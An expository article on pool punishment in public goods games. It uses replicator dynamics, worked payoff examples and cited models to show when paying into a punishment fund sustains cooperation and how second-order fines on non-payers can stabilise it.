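# Pool punishment in public goods games: when replicator dynamics sustain or erode cooperation

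## The public goods game, the punishment pool and the replicator equation

Pool punishment enforces contributions to a shared benefit. Members of a group pay into a fund before they know whether anyone will cheat, and the fund covers the cost of fining those who do not contribute. Taxes that support a police force work this way. Game theorists study the arrangement with a model called the public goods game, and they mainly ask whether people who pay for enforcement can persist among people who leave that expense to others. Enforcement is itself a shared benefit, since everyone who contributes gains from well-funded police, including those who paid nothing towards them.

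Evolutionary game theory tracks how common each behavior becomes in a large population whose members occasionally copy someone who is doing better. It does not assume that anyone reasons the question through.

### The game and its two payoff rules

In a public goods game, each of N players decides whether to put an amount c into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by a factor r, larger than 1, and shares it out. *The Dynamics of Public Goods* (Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund, 2004) describes a laboratory version in which an experimenter gives each of six strangers ten dollars, triples the pot and divides it equally among the six. If all six put in everything, each ends up with thirty dollars. But each dollar returns only fifty cents to its contributor, so each player does better by contributing nothing, and if nobody contributes, each ends up with only the original ten dollars. Many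 people contribute at first, but over repeated rounds contributions decline and eventually stop.

Models in this field use two rules for sharing the pot. Under one, all N players receive an equal part, contributors and defectors alike. Under the other, each contribution goes only to the N − 1 other players, so contributors see nothing of their own money again. Take a group of five with c = 1 and r = 3. If everyone shares, a contribution of 1 becomes 3 and pays 0.6 to each of the five. If only the others share, it pays 0.75 to each of the four. A player's payoff then depends on how many of the four co-players contribute:

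| Co-players who contribute | Shared by all: defector | Shared by all: contributor | Others only: defector | Others only: contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

A group of five contributors earns 2 a head under either rule, and a group of five defectors earns nothing. Yet in every row the defector is ahead of the contributor, and always by the same amount: 0.4 if all share the pot, 1 if only the others do. This amount is the net cost of contributing, k, meaning what a contributor loses after any return on the player's own contribution. In general

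k = c(1 − r/N) if the pot is shared by all,

k = c if it goes to the others only.

Apart from k, the two rules differ only in how much a player receives from the co-players' contributions, and this amount is the same for contributors and defectors. One set of formulas in k therefore covers both rules.

The choice of rule matters more when groups can shrink. With r = 3 and a pot shared by all, a contributor in a group of two gets back 1.5 for every 1 put in, and the dilemma disappears. *Social Control and the Social Contract* (Sigmund, Hauert and colleagues, 2010), a survey of games that players may decline to join, therefore mostly uses the others-only rule, under which a player does better by defecting in a group of any size. *Evolutionary dynamics in the public goods games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) shares the pot among all, with the same N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1 as in the table.

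### Paying for fines in advance

With a punishment pool, some players are pool punishers, who contribute c to the public good like any cooperator and also pay a fee G into the pool before play. A defector then loses B for each pool punisher in the group, so three punishers cost a defector 3B. Sigmund, Hauert and colleagues interpret this loss as an average, since twice as many punishers means twice as many inspections, which makes a free rider twice as likely to be caught. Cooperators who pay c but not G are second-order free riders, because the fines protect them even though they don't help fund the pool.

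Most theory and most experiments have instead dealt with peer punishment, in which individuals fine defectors after play and pay a cost for each defector they fine. If a peer punisher pays 0.7 per defector and a pool punisher pays a fixed fee of 0.7, they pay the same when the group has one defector. The peer punisher pays nothing when there are no defectors and 2.8 when there are four. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, describe peer punishment as reactive and similar to revenge, and pool punishment as requiring planning.

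Because the fee is fixed, a lone pool punisher among defectors avoids the ruinous costs that a lone peer punisher faces. But once everybody contributes, peer punishers earn exactly as much as cooperators, while pool punishers keep paying the fee and earn less. Because the fee is paid beforehand, a group with a pool can identify who has and hasn't paid even when nobody defects. It can therefore fine its second-order free riders, which is much harder for peer punishers to do.

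Pool punishment was studied before it had that name. In 1986 the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi ran the first public goods experiment with punishment. His players decided how much to pay into a punishment pool before they contributed to the public good, and the size of the pool set the fine on whoever contributed least. A few years later the political economist Elinor Ostrom described a similar arrangement after studying pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems. *Governing the Commons* models two herders who share a meadow. Each earns 10 if both limit their herds and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Ostrom lets the herders sign a contract and hire an enforcer, whose cost they split. The contract binds only if both agree to it, and both will agree if each one's share of the cost is below 10. In *Reflections on the Commons*, the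 book's opening chapter, Ostrom (1990) warns that such self-financed enforcement "is no panacea", since the monitoring may break down or the enforcer may fail to act.

Ostrom's herders cannot benefit from enforcement without paying for it, because their contract needs everyone's consent. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, dropped this requirement, let each player choose separately whether to pay, and called the arrangement pool punishment. Their model is the one described above, with the fee G and the fine B per punisher. They deliberately kept it simple. They do not specify how the players set up the pool or, in their phrase, "who guards the guardians", and the payoffs do not tie the total fines to the money in the fund.

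### From copying to the replicator equation

A very large population consists of cooperators, defectors and pool punishers in shares x, y and z, with x + y + z = 1. Groups of N repeatedly form at random from the whole population. The strategies' average payoffs, P_x, P_y and P_z, depend on the current shares.

From time to time, a player compares payoffs with another member of the population chosen at random. If the other earns more, the player adopts the other's strategy with probability q times the difference in payoffs, where q is a constant small enough to keep this probability below 1. Otherwise the player keeps the same strategy.

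Consider the traffic between cooperators and defectors. A reconsidering player is a cooperator with probability x and picks a defector with probability y. If defectors earn more, cooperators therefore lose members at the rate q·x·y·(P_y − P_x). If cooperators earn more, the traffic runs the other way and they gain members at the rate q·x·y·(P_x − P_y). One expression covers both cases, because it changes sign when the payoff difference does. The traffic between cooperators and punishers works in the same way, and the two together give

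dx/dt = q·x·[ y(P_x − P_y) + z(P_x − P_z) ].

Since the shares add up to 1, the square bracket equals P_x − P̄, where P̄ = xP_x + yP_y + zP_z is the average payoff in the population. The constant q affects only the speed, so a suitable unit of time removes it:

dx/dt = x(P_x − P̄), dy/dt = y(P_y − P̄), dz/dt = z(P_z − P̄).

In the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, a strategy's share grows at a rate proportional to the share itself and to the margin by which the strategy's payoff exceeds the average. By the law of large numbers, the number of players who switch strategies in a short interval stays so close to its expected value in a population of millions that a smooth curve can approximate the random process.

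Imitation can lead to the replicator equation in both two-player and N-player games even if players don't know average payoffs. In *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024), each player compares the result of a single game with another player's and copies only those who did better. A cooperator may therefore copy a lucky defector even when defectors do worse on average. But defectors also copy lucky cooperators, and because the probability of switching is linear in the payoff difference, the net flow between the two strategies is proportional to the difference in their average payoffs, as in the replicator equation.

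The argument depends on linearity, but many simulations use the nonlinear Fermi rule, under which a player with payoff P_i copies one with payoff P_j with probability 1/(1 + exp[−s(P_j − P_i)]), where s measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. In *Social Control and the Social Contract*, Sigmund and colleagues describe two limits of this rule in an infinite population. If s is very small, the curve is nearly straight and the replicator equation results, apart from the speed. If s is very large, players who compare payoffs always copy the one with the higher payoff. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that a strategy then grows when its payoff exceeds the population median, whereas under the replicator equation it must exceed the mean.

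The choice of copying rule has a limited effect on what follows. With two strategies present, the direction of change depends only on which one has the higher payoff, so it is the same under every rule of this family. Hofbauer and Sigmund also report a theorem by Ross Cressman that, near a rest point, all smooth rules under which strategies with higher payoffs grow faster behave like the replicator equation up to a change of speed. Away from the rest points, the paths differ, and the set of starting mixes that leads to each outcome can differ too.

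### What the equation leaves out

The most important thing the replicator equation leaves out is chance. In a finite population a strategy can die out through bad luck, and if people only ever imitate, everyone eventually adopts the same strategy and keeps it. The derivation in *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (2025) includes a random term that vanishes as the number of agents goes to infinity. This supports ignoring chance in a large population over any fixed period, but less so over very long ones. *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) compares the replicator equation with the Moran process, a standard random model of a finite population, and finds that the two correspond less closely than one might expect, even when the population is large. A large finite population lingers near the mix at only some of the equation's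 rest points, and the paper gives a criterion for identifying them.

The replicator equation also cannot introduce new strategies. Each strategy's rate of change is proportional to its share, so a strategy that nobody uses stays at zero however well it would do. Modellers add a term for random switching to let people experiment. In the textbook *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, a small fraction μ of revisions are random choices among the n strategies. This adds μ(1/n − x_i) to the rate of change of x_i, the share of strategy i, and multiplies the imitation part by 1 − μ. *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (2025) applies an equation of this type to groups with rewards and fines. Modellers who use the plain replicator equation usually start with all strategies present, if only in traces, and see which traces grow.

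The model also leaves out neighbourhoods. People who deal with the same few neighbours can form clusters of cooperators, but in random groups cooperators have no way to stay together. Finally, the equation assumes gradual change. If a large part of the population changes strategy at once, the shares can overshoot. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) examines three models that all approach the replicator equation as the time steps shrink, and finds that with longer steps their behaviour differs drastically, even in the simplest games.

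### Reading the triangle

The shares of three strategies add up to 1, so each mix can be drawn as a point in a triangle with equal sides, whose corners are "all cooperators", "all defectors" and "all pool punishers". The closer the point lies to a corner, the larger the share of that strategy. The centre is the mix with a third of each, and on each edge one strategy is absent. The replicator equation gives each point a direction and a speed, so a population traces a path through the triangle. With a fourth strategy, the triangle becomes a pyramid with four triangular faces.

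Two features hold for every game. The corners are rest points, because a population with only one strategy has nothing else to copy. And a path that starts on an edge never leaves it. Along an edge the equation takes a simple form. If only cooperators and defectors are present, then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_x − P_y),

and without punishers the payoff difference is just −k. Cooperators therefore decline from any starting mix. With k = 1, a population that begins with 90 per cent cooperators has fewer than 6 per cent after five units of time; with k = 0.4 the same decline takes twelve and a half.

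On other edges the payoff difference may change sign. Suppose it does so once. If each strategy does better when rare, the population moves toward the point of equal payoffs and the two strategies coexist. If each does better when common, the population moves away from that point to one end or the other, depending on which side it started, and the edge is bistable.

A rest point is stable here if the population returns to it after any small disturbance. To test a corner, we take each absent strategy in turn and subtract the residents' payoff from what a few newcomers using that strategy would earn. The corner is stable if every difference is negative and unstable if any is positive. If none is positive but at least one is zero, the test is inconclusive. A rest point on an edge, where two strategies earn the same, is stable if the mix recovers along the edge and newcomers with the third strategy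 would earn less than the residents. A rest point inside the triangle is stable if all eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix of how each growth rate responds to a small change in each share, have negative real parts. At a corner, these eigenvalues are the newcomers' payoff differences.

The appendix of *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment* (2025) considers a population of defectors whose groups share the pot among all members. The two eigenvalues are −k for a cooperating newcomer and −k − γ(N − 1) for a peer punisher, who must pay γ to fine each of N − 1 defectors. With the values used above (k = 0.4, γ = 0.7 and N = 5), the eigenvalues are −0.4 and −3.2. Both are negative, so this population is stable against either newcomer.

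### The three payoff gaps

The replicator equation for the pool game needs only the differences between payoffs. Suppose that everyone must play. Each of a player's N − 1 co-players contributes to the pot with probability x + z, because cooperators and pool punishers both contribute. Let A be what a player can expect to receive from those contributions. It equals rc(x + z) under the others-only rule and (N − 1)/N times as much if all share the pot. Either way it is the same for all three strategies. A player also meets (N − 1)z pool punishers on average, and each costs a defector B. Hence

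P_x = A − k for a cooperator,

P_y = A − (N − 1)Bz for a defector,

P_z = A − k − G for a pool punisher.

A drops out on subtraction, which leaves three gaps:

Cooperator minus defector: −k + (N − 1)Bz

Punisher minus cooperator: −G

Punisher minus defector: −k − G + (N − 1)Bz

The payoff gaps depend on z but not on x or y, so a defector's payoff relative to the others depends on how common punishers are, and not on whether the rest of the population cooperates. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of two strategies' shares grows or shrinks at a rate equal to the gap between their payoffs. The ratio of punishers to cooperators, z/x, therefore shrinks at the constant rate G whatever the mix. In a finite population of M players, cooperators cannot meet themselves, which under the others-only rule widens a defector's advantage slightly, by rc/(M − 1), or about 0.03 for M = 100, r = 3 and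 c = 1.

The running example from here on is the others-only game with N = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and B = G = 0.7, values that Sigmund and colleagues use in the simulations of *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*. Here k = 1 and (N − 1)B = 2.8, so the gaps are

Cooperator minus defector: −1 + 2.8z

Punisher minus cooperator: −0.7

Punisher minus defector: −1.7 + 2.8z

Each player earns 2 in a population of cooperators, 1.3 in a population of pool punishers and 0 in a population of defectors. Pool punishment therefore uses up about a third of the gains from cooperation, but still leaves everyone far better off than universal defection.

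In a population of 20 per cent cooperators, 30 per cent defectors and 50 per cent punishers, cooperators earn 1.1, defectors 0.7 and punishers 0.4, for an average of 0.63. Fines leave defectors earning well below cooperators, but defectors still earn more than the average because the punishers' fees lower it. The defectors' share therefore grows at a rate of 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.021. The cooperators' share grows at 0.094, while the punishers' share falls at 0.115. As the punishers' share falls, so does the fine on defectors.

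## Everyone must play and only defectors are fined

In the mix at the end of the last section, the punishers' share was falling, and the fines on defectors were falling with it. Nothing in the compulsory game reverses this. A population with even a trace of both cooperators and defectors ends with everyone defecting, no matter how large the fine is or how many punishers there were at the start. Yet punishers can beat defectors when no one else is present, so the explanation has to involve the cooperators.

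### Two strategies at a time

If the population has only cooperators and defectors, the defectors take over from any starting mix.

If it has only cooperators and punishers, the fund has nobody to fine, but the punishers still pay the fee. They earn G less than cooperators in any mix, and the cooperators' share follows

dx/dt = G·x(1 − x).

When defectors replace cooperators, their share grows by the same equation, with k in place of G. In the running example, cooperators who start as 1 per cent of a population otherwise made up of punishers reach half of it after 6.6 units of time.

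Between punishers and defectors, the outcome depends on the starting mix. A defector saves k + G compared with a punisher, and loses (N − 1)Bz in fines on average. If (N − 1)B is below k + G, defectors come out ahead even in a group full of punishers, and they win from every start. If (N − 1)B is larger, the two strategies earn the same at

z = (k + G)/((N − 1)B),

and the edge is bistable. In the running example this tipping point lies at 1.7/2.8, or 0.61. With 70 per cent punishers and 30 per cent defectors, the defectors die out; with half of each, the punishers do. Liu and colleagues, who share the pot among all players, add a cost τ that each punisher pays to monitor the group. In the pool game this has the same effect as raising the fee by τ. With B = G = 0.4 and τ = 0.1, their tipping point is at 0.56.

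A population of punishers therefore resists defectors. In the running example, a lone defector among punishers earns 1.1 less than they do. But a lone cooperator among punishers earns 0.7 more than they do, and a lone defector among cooperators earns 1 more than they do. Only a population of defectors resists both other strategies, since a lone cooperator there earns 1 less than the defectors and a lone punisher earns 1.7 less.

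The tipping point is also unstable. Its two eigenvalues, G and z(1 − z)(N − 1)B, are both positive (0.7 and 0.67 in the running example), so the population moves away from it along the edge and also into the interior as cooperators enter. Liu and colleagues prove that universal defection is the only stable rest point of this game. They also note that the interior of the triangle has no rest points, because punishers earn less than cooperators everywhere.

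### Why defectors win from every mixed start

Stability near the corners does not settle where a path from the middle of the triangle ends. For that, it helps to follow ratios of shares. Let m = z/x be the number of punishers per cooperator. It shrinks at the constant rate G, so

m(t) = m₀·exp(−Gt),

where m₀ is the ratio at the start. The defectors' share does not appear in this formula, and neither does the fine. Fines hurt only defectors, so they do nothing to close the gap between those who pay the fee and those who don't.

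The punishers' share cannot exceed m/(1 + m), the value it would have if there were no defectors, so it fades to zero as well. The integral of z over all future time is at most ln(1 + m₀)/G, so defectors suffer only a limited amount of punishment. The ratio of defectors to cooperators, y/x, grows at the rate k − (N − 1)Bz. Over a time t, the fines can reduce this ratio by at most a factor of (1 + m₀) raised to the power (N − 1)B/G, while the saved contributions multiply it by exp(kt). The ratio therefore grows without bound, cooperators vanish along with punishers, and y approaches 1.

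The proof requires some cooperators and some defectors at the start, however few. If a population has one cooperator for every million punishers, cooperators are as common as punishers after about 20 units of time. Sigmund and colleagues find essentially the same behaviour when they replace the replicator equation with a rule that players always copy whoever earns more, and they conclude that defectors always win the compulsory game. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (2015) likewise says that pool punishment rarely emerges in models of very large populations because of second-order free riders.

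### One run from start to finish

Suppose the running example starts with 90 per cent punishers, 9 per cent cooperators and 1 per cent defectors. The share of punishers is far above the tipping point of 0.61. The table shows the shares, in per cent, and the average payoff over time.

| Time | Cooperators | Defectors | Pool punishers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 90 | 1.32 |
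| 2 | 29 | 0.24 | 71 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 62 | 0.18 | 38 | 1.73 |
| 6 | 87 | 0.48 | 13 | 1.90 |
| 8 | 94 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 84 | 15 | 0.8 | 1.69 |
| 12 | 43 | 57 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| 14 | 9 | 91 | below 0.01 | 0.19 |

At first defectors become rarer, because a defector loses about 2.5 in fines and saves only 1.7 compared with a punisher. Cooperators pay neither the fee nor the fines, so their share grows. The defectors' share reaches its minimum of about 0.17 per cent near t = 3.4, when punishers make up a little under half of the population. Defectors still earn less than cooperators then, but they earn as much as the average, which the punishers' fees lower. From about t = 4.1 the punishers' share is below k/((N − 1)B), or 0.36, and defectors earn more than cooperators too.

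The average payoff keeps rising after that and peaks at about 1.93 near t = 7, close to the maximum of 2, because the population has almost stopped paying for enforcement and still has few defectors. The collapse follows shortly after the peak, so the average payoff alone gives little warning of it.

A formula reproduces the run without solving the equations step by step. As long as defectors are rare, the punishers' share is close to m/(1 + m). Putting this into the growth rate of y/x and integrating gives

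y/x ≈ (y₀/x₀)·exp(kt)·[(1 + m)/(1 + m₀)]^((N − 1)B/G).

In this example, y₀/x₀ = 1/9, m₀ = 10 and the exponent is 4. At t = 4, m has fallen to 0.61. The exponential factor is then 55 and the bracket, raised to the fourth power, is 0.00046, so y/x is 0.0028 and defectors make up 0.17 per cent of the population. The formula gives 2.5 per cent at t = 8 and 55 per cent at t = 12, where the full equations give 57 per cent. The formula slightly understates the share of defectors because it ignores how their presence makes punishers a little rarer.

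The bracket never falls below 1/(1 + m₀), here 1/11, so punishment can cut the ratio of defectors to cooperators by a factor of at most 11⁴, or 14,641, over the whole run. From t = 9.6 on, exp(t) exceeds this number. By then at the latest, the ratio is back to its starting value, and almost nobody is left to fine defectors.

### Larger fines and smaller fees

Raising the fine lowers the tipping point on the edge between punishers and defectors, from 0.61 at B = 0.7 to 0.06 at B = 7. The tipping point never reaches zero, because a lone punisher in a large population of defectors pays k + G and meets hardly any of them. When cooperators are present, a larger fine doesn't change how fast the ratio of punishers to cooperators falls.

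Raising the fine tenfold reduces the share of punishers needed to keep defectors down. In the run above, defectors out-earn cooperators once punishers fall below 36 per cent, which takes 4.1 units of time. With the higher fine, the threshold is 3.6 per cent, which the population reaches at t = 8.0. The delay is only about four units of time because the punishers' share declines exponentially.

In the equations, the defectors' share falls below one in 10³⁸ before it recovers. In any real population, a share that small would mean no defectors at all, so in practice the fine would wipe them out. Cooperators would still replace the punishers, however, and the punishment fund would be empty when someone next tried defecting.

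Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, reach the same conclusion for a pool with a different fining rule. A defector pays the same fine whether the group contains one punisher or several. Groups of five share the pot among all members, with r = 3, c = 1 and a fee of 0.7, so a defector saves 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 compared with a punisher. Without cooperators, punishers need 46 per cent of the population to drive out defectors if the fine is 1.2, and only 6 per cent if it is 5. With cooperators present, the well-mixed population still moves to universal defection, which is stable at any fine. The exp(−Gt) argument also applies here, because it does not depend on how the pool sets its fines.

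Lowering the fee slows the punishers' decline in proportion. With G = 0.07 instead of 0.7, their share takes about 41 units of time to fall to 36 per cent, ten times as long as before. Where there are no cooperators, the lower fee also moves the tipping point from 0.61 to 0.38, which makes it harder for defectors to spread. But unless the fee is exactly zero, punishers earn less than cooperators in every mix, and the ratio of punishers to cooperators still goes to zero.

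### Peer punishers pay only when someone defects

Peer punishment comes close to that limiting case. With β for the fine that each peer punisher imposes on each defector, γ for the punisher's cost per fine and z now standing for the share of peer punishers, the gaps are

Cooperator minus defector: −k + (N − 1)βz

Punisher minus cooperator: −(N − 1)γy

The cost of peer punishment is proportional to y, the share of defectors. Without defectors the second gap is zero, so the edge between peer punishers and cooperators is a line of rest points. In the pool game, the corresponding edge has a steady flow towards the cooperators.

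A few defectors introduced on the line die out if the average fine exceeds k, that is, if punishers make up more than k/((N − 1)β) of the population. Under the others-only rule this share is c/((N − 1)β), or 0.36 with β = 0.7. Below it, defectors spread. The cost γ does not affect this threshold, because punishers bear it in proportion to the number of defectors, which is small at first, but it does matter when only punishers and defectors compete. With β = γ = 0.7, peer punishers need 68 per cent of the population to win, and pool punishers with the same fine and a fee of 0.7 need 61 per cent.

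If peer punishers start from the same mix as in the run above, with β = γ = 0.7, the ratio of punishers to cooperators falls only from 10 to about 9.8 as the defectors die out. Peer punishers then make up roughly 91 per cent of the population and keep that share until somebody defects again. In the pool game, the ratio has dropped to 0.6 by t = 4.

Defectors usually do appear, however. Sasaki and Uchida (2013) point out in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* that every invasion reduces the punishers relative to the cooperators, and that nothing reverses the loss. If small groups of defectors keep arriving through error or immigration, the mix slides along the line of rest points until it passes the threshold, and the next defectors take over. With the numbers used here, this takes roughly ninety invasions of 1 per cent each. In Sasaki and Uchida's own example, the pot goes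 to all five players, the fine is 0.5 and the cost of punishing is 0.03, so the threshold lies at 20 per cent punishers. A low cost slows the slide but does not reverse it. Chance can also move a finite population along the line, which affects the contest between peer and pool punishers.

The line of rest points depends on the assumption that peer punishers can spot defectors at no cost. In Liu and colleagues' peer version of the game, punishers instead bear a monitoring cost τ of 0.1, a tenth of a contribution, whether or not anybody defects. Cooperators then do better than punishers everywhere, so the line disappears, cooperators replace punishers on that edge too, and universal defection is again the only stable outcome. Peer punishment thus owes its advantage over pool punishment to having no fixed cost, and monitoring adds one.

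### Returns that rise with the number of contributors

So far the factor r has been the same however many people contribute. *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment* makes r increase with contributions, as happens when a shared project becomes more productive with scale. The pot goes to all N members of a group. The factor rises from a baseline r₀ by up to h, in proportion to the share of contributors. This share is measured across the whole population in the global version and within the player's own group in the local version.

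Without feedback, the minimum share of punishers that protects a fully contributing population is k/((N − 1)β), as before. Global feedback lowers it by replacing r₀ with r₀ + h in the formula for k. Local feedback lowers it further, because players who withdraw their contributions then also reduce the factor that applies to everyone else's. The model has groups of five, c = 1 and a fine of 0.1. With h = 0.5, the minimum shares are:

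| Baseline r₀ | No feedback | Global feedback | Local feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 75% | 50% | 30% |
| 4.3 | 35% | 10% | none needed |

In the bottom right-hand case, every mix of cooperators and punishers withstands a few defectors, even a mix without punishers. When a player's four co-players all contribute, contributing raises the factor to 4.8 and earns 3.8, while defecting leaves the factor at 4.7 and earns four fifths of that, or 3.76. Free riding therefore no longer earns more than contributing in a group of contributors. It still does among defectors, where a lone contributor gets back only 0.88 of the 1 put in, so universal defection stays stable in every version of the model. With no punishers at all, cooperators take over if they start above 75 per cent and die out if they start below.

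The paper presents this feedback as a partial remedy for second-order free riding, but it does not raise punishers' earnings relative to cooperators', since both gain equally from the higher multiplication factor. Cooperators therefore continue to replace punishers. This becomes harmless when returns are high enough for cooperators to resist defectors without punishment, but in that case the group has little need for punishers once everyone contributes.

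Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, let the factor depend on the composition of the group in any way. They place the game in a finite population whose members copy one another almost at random and very rarely experiment. The long-run averages then depend on the factor only in groups made up entirely of cooperators or entirely of punishers. This is because contributors and defectors in a mixed group receive equal shares of the pot, which cancel when averaged over all stages of a takeover. Only groups without defectors give contributors a return that defectors never get.

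In a population of 100 with groups of five, a fine of 0.1 and a punishment cost of 0.01, cooperators make up more than a third of the population on long-run average if the multiplication factor in fully contributing groups is above 5.2. For peer punishers, the threshold is 4.3. It is lower because punishers earn the same as cooperators when there are no defectors and do better than cooperators against defectors, on average over a takeover.

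Pool punishment would work differently under the same feedback, because pool punishers pay even when there is nobody to fine. The ratio of punishers to cooperators would still shrink as exp(−Gt), whatever the returns. But with r₀ = 4.3 and strong local feedback, the cooperators who replaced them could keep out small numbers of defectors without punishment, so the population would keep contributing after the punishment fund had disappeared.

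## Everyone must play and those who do not pay into the pool are fined too

The pool disappeared in the last section because cooperators earned G more than punishers in every mix, and fines on defectors could not change that. A second-order fine reduces this advantage by punishing cooperators too. Each pool punisher in a group lowers a defector's payoff by B and a cooperator's by αB, where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the case Sigmund and colleagues analyse, the pool fines people who contribute but skip the fee as heavily as people who do neither. They find that the compulsory game then ends with either only punishers or only defectors, depending on the starting mix.

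### Two conditions for a stable pool

A cooperator meets (N − 1)z punishers on average and so loses α(N − 1)Bz. Nothing changes for defectors or punishers. The payoff gaps become

Cooperator minus defector: −k + (1 − α)(N − 1)Bz

Punisher minus cooperator: −G + α(N − 1)Bz

Punisher minus defector: −k − G + (N − 1)Bz

In a population made up almost entirely of punishers, z is close to 1. A lone cooperator there saves the fee but pays the second-order fine, and does worse than the punishers if

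α(N − 1)B > G.

For a lone defector, the condition is the one from the last section:

(N − 1)B > k + G.

A population of punishers resists both kinds of newcomer when both inequalities hold. In the running example, these are 2.8α > 0.7 and 2.8 > 1.7, so α must exceed 0.25. At α = 0.5, a lone cooperator earns 0.7 less than the punishers, whereas it would earn 0.7 more without the second-order fine.

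The same two conditions appear in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* and, for a pool with a cost per head, in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024). If the fine per punisher equals the fee, as in the running example, the condition on cooperators simplifies to α > 1/(N − 1). The fine on non-payers must then exceed a quarter of the defectors' fine in groups of five, but only a seventh in groups of eight, because each non-payer there faces more punishers.

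A population of defectors is as stable as before, whatever α and B are, because it contains nobody to impose either fine.

### Which starting mixes lead to punishment

All three strategies earn the same only if z equals both G/(α(N − 1)B) and (k + G)/((N − 1)B). These are equal only when α = G/(k + G), which is 0.41 in the running example. At that value, every mix with 61 per cent punishers is an unstable rest point. At any other α, the interior of the triangle has no rest point, so no mix of the three strategies can last.

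The two numbers are the tipping points on two edges of the triangle. The first is the share of punishers needed when everyone else is a cooperator, and the second is the share needed when everyone else is a defector. Only the tipping point against cooperators depends on α:

| α | Punishers needed against cooperators only | Punishers needed against defectors only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | no share is enough | 61% |
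| 0.3 | 83% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 61% |
| 1 | 25% | 61% |

A curve through the triangle joins the two tipping points. Punishers take over from mixes on one side of it, while mixes on the other side end in universal defection. If the punishers' share is above both tipping points, they earn more than either rival and keep growing. If it is below both, they earn less than either and die out. Between the two, the outcome depends on the mix of cooperators and defectors. For example, when α = 1 and punishers make up 45 per cent of the population, they pass 61 per cent after about one unit of time and take over if another 50 per cent are cooperators and 5 per cent are defectors. If the other players are split equally between cooperators and defectors, the punishers' share barely changes at first and then falls for good.

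In the last section, a population with 90 per cent punishers, 9 per cent cooperators and 1 per cent defectors ended in universal defection. With α = 0.5, punishers take over from the same start. Cooperators fall to one in a thousand after about seven units of time, and defectors disappear even faster. But a population with a third of each strategy still ends in universal defection at every α up to 1.

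Raising α always helps the punishers in this model. A larger second-order fine leaves fewer cooperators per punisher, so punishers make up more of the population and defectors pay larger fines too. The extra fines cost nothing to impose in this model, but this assumption matters when the pool has a limited budget.

### What the pool costs its members

Once everyone is a punisher, nobody pays the second-order fine. In the running example, each player then earns 1.3, which is 0.7 less than in a population of cooperators, and the whole difference comes from the fee.

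A smaller fee would reduce this loss, but it also weakens the pool if the fine shrinks with it. Suppose that B always equals G. The condition on defectors then becomes G > k/(N − 2), so in the running example any fee above a third of a contribution can protect a population of punishers. A fee of 0.4 would leave each punisher with 1.6, but punishers would need 88 per cent of the population to drive out defectors, compared with 61 per cent at a fee of 0.7. A fee of 1 lowers this threshold to 50 per cent but leaves each punisher with 1. Pools with lower fees are therefore harder to establish by imitation.

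### Why a pool can find those who have not paid

Peer punishers struggle to fine second-order free riders because they cannot recognise them in a group without defectors, where nobody has any occasion to punish. Sigmund and colleagues therefore let second-order peer fines operate only in groups with at least one defector. For a given punisher and cooperator in a group of N, the probability that one of the other N − 2 members defects is

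1 − (1 − y)^(N − 2).

With N = 5 and 1 per cent defectors, this is 3 per cent. The fine on cooperators therefore nearly vanishes when defectors are rare, which is when cooperators start to replace punishers. In simulations, second-order fines hardly changed the course of peer punishment.

A pool avoids this problem because payments into it are recorded before play. Sigmund and colleagues add that the fee is a costly signal that is hard to fake. If the fund is visible beforehand, would-be defectors can also see the risk they face, whereas anonymous peer punishers reveal themselves only when it is too late.

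If each punisher has to spend τ on checking the record, the condition becomes α(N − 1)B > G + τ. With τ = 0.1 in the running example, the threshold for α rises from 0.25 to 0.29. The protection remains as long as the fine on non-payers can rise to cover this cost.

### Third-order free riders

A familiar objection to second-order fines is that they only move the problem up a level, because third-order free riders can leave others to bear the cost of fining those who do not pay for fines. Sigmund and colleagues accept this objection for peer punishment. Players rarely have to use high-order punishment, so those who would not carry it out lose nothing, and each level of enforcement can decay in turn.

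Whether the objection applies to a pool depends on how the pool collects its money. Suppose fining defectors costs each payer G, fining non-payers costs a further H, and players may pay G alone without penalty. These partial payers always earn H more than full payers, so, by the argument of the last section, the ratio of full payers to partial payers shrinks in proportion to exp(−Ht). With H = 0.05, it halves about every fourteen units of time. Once full payers make up less than G/(α(N − 1)B) of the population, cooperators earn more than partial payers, and the pool collapses as before.

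The regress stops if the pool charges a single fee and fines everyone who has not paid all of it. A partial payer among full payers then saves H and loses α(N − 1)B. This fine must already exceed the whole fee to deter cooperators who do not pay, so it also exceeds any part of the fee. The same fine therefore protects the money that funds enforcement.

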